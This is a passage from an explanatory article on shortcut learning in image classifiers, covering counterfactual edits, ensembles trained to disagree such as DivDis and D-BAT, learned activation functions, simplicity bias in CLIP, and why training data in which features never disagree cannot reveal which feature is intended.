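Suppose the core feature has strength 2, the background 3 and a nearby object 1.5. If only the background disagrees with the label, the total is 2 − 3 + 1.5 = 0.5 and the answer is right. An edit that replaces the object removes its support, so the total drops to −1 and the answer becomes wrong. But when both shortcuts disagree with the label, which is the worst case, the same edit raises the total from −2.5 to −1. Fixing one shortcut can therefore make a network look worse on another even as its worst-case behaviour improves. Editing only the background would have been enough, since the worst total would then be 2 − 1.5 = 0.5.

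Bad edits can undo the benefit. Suppose an automatic editor turns a water bird into a land bird but keeps the old label, and an automatic checker accepts the image. The core feature then no longer fits all the training labels, but a remaining shortcut might. In a simulation with otherwise perfect labels, one such image among 1,000 reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. Weight decay made the classifier more tolerant of such errors.

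Alavi's full procedure looks for candidate shortcuts in the model's mistakes. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, a benchmark with two shortcuts, it beat every method that used group labels when it could choose edits from a library of the exact operations used to build the benchmarks. With edits made by generative models, it did better than ordinary training on five of six benchmarks, but worse than with the exact edits. Much of its best performance therefore came from knowing in advance what kinds of shortcut to expect.

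### Training models to differ

A developer who doesn't know what the shortcut is could train several models, hoping that one uses the intended feature. An ordinary ensemble averages the outputs of networks trained with different random seeds, which cancels errors that differ between the networks. But the networks share an inductive bias, so they tend to learn the same shortcut and fail on the same images.

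Morwani and colleagues measured how much the errors of two models differ:

mistake diversity = 1 − (number of images both get wrong) / (number of errors by the model with fewer).

Mistake diversity was only 2.9% for two independently trained networks on Waterbirds. Training the second network without the few input directions that the first relied on most raised it to 14.5%, and from 3.9% to 21.2% on a two-class version of Imagenette. Averaging these two networks also gave better accuracy under random noise than averaging two independently trained ones. The method needs no extra information, but the networks still share most of their errors, and resistance to random noise doesn't show that either network uses the intended feature.

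Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, train all the models together and penalise them for relying on the same features. The loss is

Σᵢ error(gᵢ) + λ Σ_{i≠j} Σₓ ∇gᵢ(x) · ∇gⱼ(x),

where ∇gᵢ(x) records how model i's highest score changes with each part of its input. If two models respond to the same parts in the same way, the product of their gradients is large.

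They tested this on collages of four small pictures, each of which predicted the label perfectly. The table shows the accuracy of the best model when only one of the four pictures was informative in the test images. Guessing would score 50%.

| | MNIST digit | SVHN house number | Fashion-MNIST clothing | CIFAR-10 photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 networks with different seeds | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
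| 32 networks trained to differ | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| Trained with only that picture informative | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |

All 32 ordinary networks used only the digit, and adding the squared-output penalty of Pezeshki and colleagues did not change this. Together, the networks trained to differ used all four pictures, though most of these networks still preferred the easier ones.

The gains were smaller on photographs of people doing things in unfamiliar places, such as climbing on ice after training on pictures of rock climbing. The accuracy of the best of 64 models rose from 64.9% to 67.1%. Teney and colleagues picked the best model by its test results, so these figures are what a perfect choice would achieve. In practice, a developer needs another way to choose, such as a few labelled exceptions or a person who checks which part of the image each model uses.

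*Diversify and Disambiguate* includes this choice in its method, DivDis. The network has one shared body and several last layers, or heads. All the heads learn to predict the training labels, while a penalty makes their predictions on unlabelled images statistically independent. Demanding complete disagreement wouldn't work well, because two heads can give opposite answers while using the same feature. Another term in the loss keeps each head from giving every image the same label. The unlabelled images must come from the setting where the model will be used and include new combinations of the features.

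The developer then labels a few of the images on which the heads disagree most and keeps the head that gets most of them right. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels in most experiments, and sometimes one was enough. On a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird during training, the chosen head reached 82.4% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. With four labels, DivDis also did better than last-layer retraining with 128, but the comparison favours DivDis because it also had access to a large set of unlabelled images with mixed backgrounds. On the original CelebA data, DivDis reached only 55.0%, well below Group DRO and last-layer retraining.

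### What the unlabelled images have to contain

The penalty in DivDis works best when the two features are unrelated in the unlabelled images. A head that uses the bird and a head that uses the background share no information in that case, so their penalty is zero. If the bird and the background match in 90% of the images, the same two heads share 0.53 bits per image, and the penalty pushes them away from the correct solution. If the bird and the background always match, the heads share a full bit, as two identical heads would.

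Benoit, Jiang and colleagues confirmed this pattern in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023), using pictures that each joined a digit and a vehicle. DivDis did best when the two features matched half the time, while D-BAT, which rewards outright disagreement, did best when they never matched. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other match rates, and both methods dropped to chance as the match rate approached 100%.

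They also proved that variety alone does not guarantee an accurate classifier. For n unlabelled images with two possible labels, there can be 2n − 1 classifiers that all fit the training data and disagree with each other on at least half of the images, yet none labels more than half of the images correctly. For 100 images, that is 199 classifiers. Methods of this kind succeed with two models only because the network's inductive bias already favours features that people find meaningful.

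The result therefore still depends on the architecture. Benoit and colleagues trained D-BAT on the same labelled photographs with two different sets of unlabelled ones. A simple feedforward network reached 89.2% accuracy with one set and 55.4% with the other, while a ResNet-18 reached 56.7% and 77.0%. On Waterbirds and a collection of household objects, using the second-best network instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and training more than two models did not recover the loss.

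### Changing the activation function

The methods above mostly work around a network's inductive bias. Researchers can also change the bias itself by replacing the activation function, such as ReLU or tanh, that hidden units apply to their input. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues used an algorithm to design a new activation function for each task. They describe each function by the heights of about 50 points joined by straight lines, so it can be smooth, jagged or wavy.

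The search uses two loops. The inner loop trains a network from random weights with a fixed activation function. The outer loop then changes the activation function in the direction that lowers validation error. Each round starts with new weights and a new split of the data, so the function cannot depend on one lucky start. The researchers measured complexity by adding up all the changes in the network's output along a straight line from one training example to another.

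For classifying small images, the ReLU was already close to the best activation function. Starting from a ReLU, the search found a slightly smoother curve, similar to one many networks already use, and accuracy hardly changed. But when the same networks had to predict the class as a number, such as a digit's value, jagged activation functions did clearly better, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.

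They saw a similar benefit on 16 sets of tabular data. Ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, which divide the data by sharp thresholds such as "older than 40". With a learned function applied separately to each column, the networks did as well as the trees and sometimes better. The best level of complexity varied between tables, and the ReLU did quite well on a few. A weaker preference for simplicity would probably have worked better on some tables, which qualifies Goldblum and colleagues' argument that one broad preference for simplicity suits many kinds of data.

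The largest gains came on arithmetic with remainders, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by 27. ReLU networks often memorise the training examples long before they work on new ones, a delay known as grokking. With a wavy learned activation function, a network learned the rule about ten times faster.

Teney and colleagues also tried to control which shortcut a network learns. They trained networks on images that each joined a digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph. A ReLU network relied on the digit alone, but one learned activation function shifted the preference towards the photograph, and another made the preference for the digit stronger. Finding these functions required validation images in which only the intended picture was informative. The effect was temporary, since the networks went back to relying on the digit if they were trained long enough. Changing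 the architecture can therefore alter what a network learns early in training without changing the solution that gradient descent eventually reaches.

### Simplicity bias in large image models

Those experiments used small feedforward networks, while *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* examines CLIP, a much larger model. The study measures simplicity bias by comparing how sensitive the model's output is to coarse patterns in an image and to fine detail. To strengthen the bias in the ResNet versions of CLIP, the researchers replaced the ReLU with a smoother activation function. In a ResNet-50 trained further on CIFAR-10, this raised the ratio of coarse to fine sensitivity from 1.59 to as much as 2.42.

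A stronger bias helped on images from a somewhat different source, raising the ResNet-50's accuracy from 90.2% to 92.3% on one new collection of CIFAR-style pictures. But it also made the network easier to fool. Accuracy fell from 41.2% to 26.6% against a standard attack that uses the network's gradients to find a small, harmful change to the image. Part of that drop may instead be because a smoother network can give the attacker more useful gradients.

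The best setting varied with the task and the architecture. Wildlife-camera pictures, which contain more fine detail, needed less smoothing than CIFAR-10 pictures. On the wildlife pictures, the vision Transformer, which already had a stronger simplicity bias, did best on average when the researchers slightly weakened that bias. Most of these differences are only a few percentage points. They support adjusting the bias to the task, but they don't give a rule for choosing the setting before testing it.

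### When the features never disagree

Every method that reliably made networks use the intended feature drew on information beyond ordinary labelled examples. Suppose that in all the available images, labelled or not, every water bird is over water and every land bird is over land. One developer wants to classify the birds and another wants to classify the backgrounds. Their training data are identical, so any method produces the same classifier for both. On a picture of a water bird in a forest, its answer is right for one developer and wrong for the other. Over all such pictures, its accuracies for the two developers add up to 100%, so no method can do better than chance for both.

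The argument resembles the no-free-lunch theorem but needs only two possible targets. It applies however many images the developers collect, as long as none of them breaks the match. A network strongly biased towards shape would work well for the first developer, but only because someone chose an architecture or training method that happened to suit that purpose. Teney and colleagues make the same point about their photographs of activities, which could equally well be used to train a model to recognise places. Alavi frames the point in terms of causes, noting that two accounts of what determines the label can predict the same labels for the training data but different labels for every image in which a shortcut fails.

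Developers can supply the missing information in several ways. They can use group labels to identify the exceptions, or edit an image's background and keep its label to show that the background can change without affecting the label. Unlabelled images that combine features in new ways can show that two features are separate, but not which one the developer wants the classifier to use. Once a method has found one classifier for each feature, one correctly labelled image on which they disagree is enough to choose between them.
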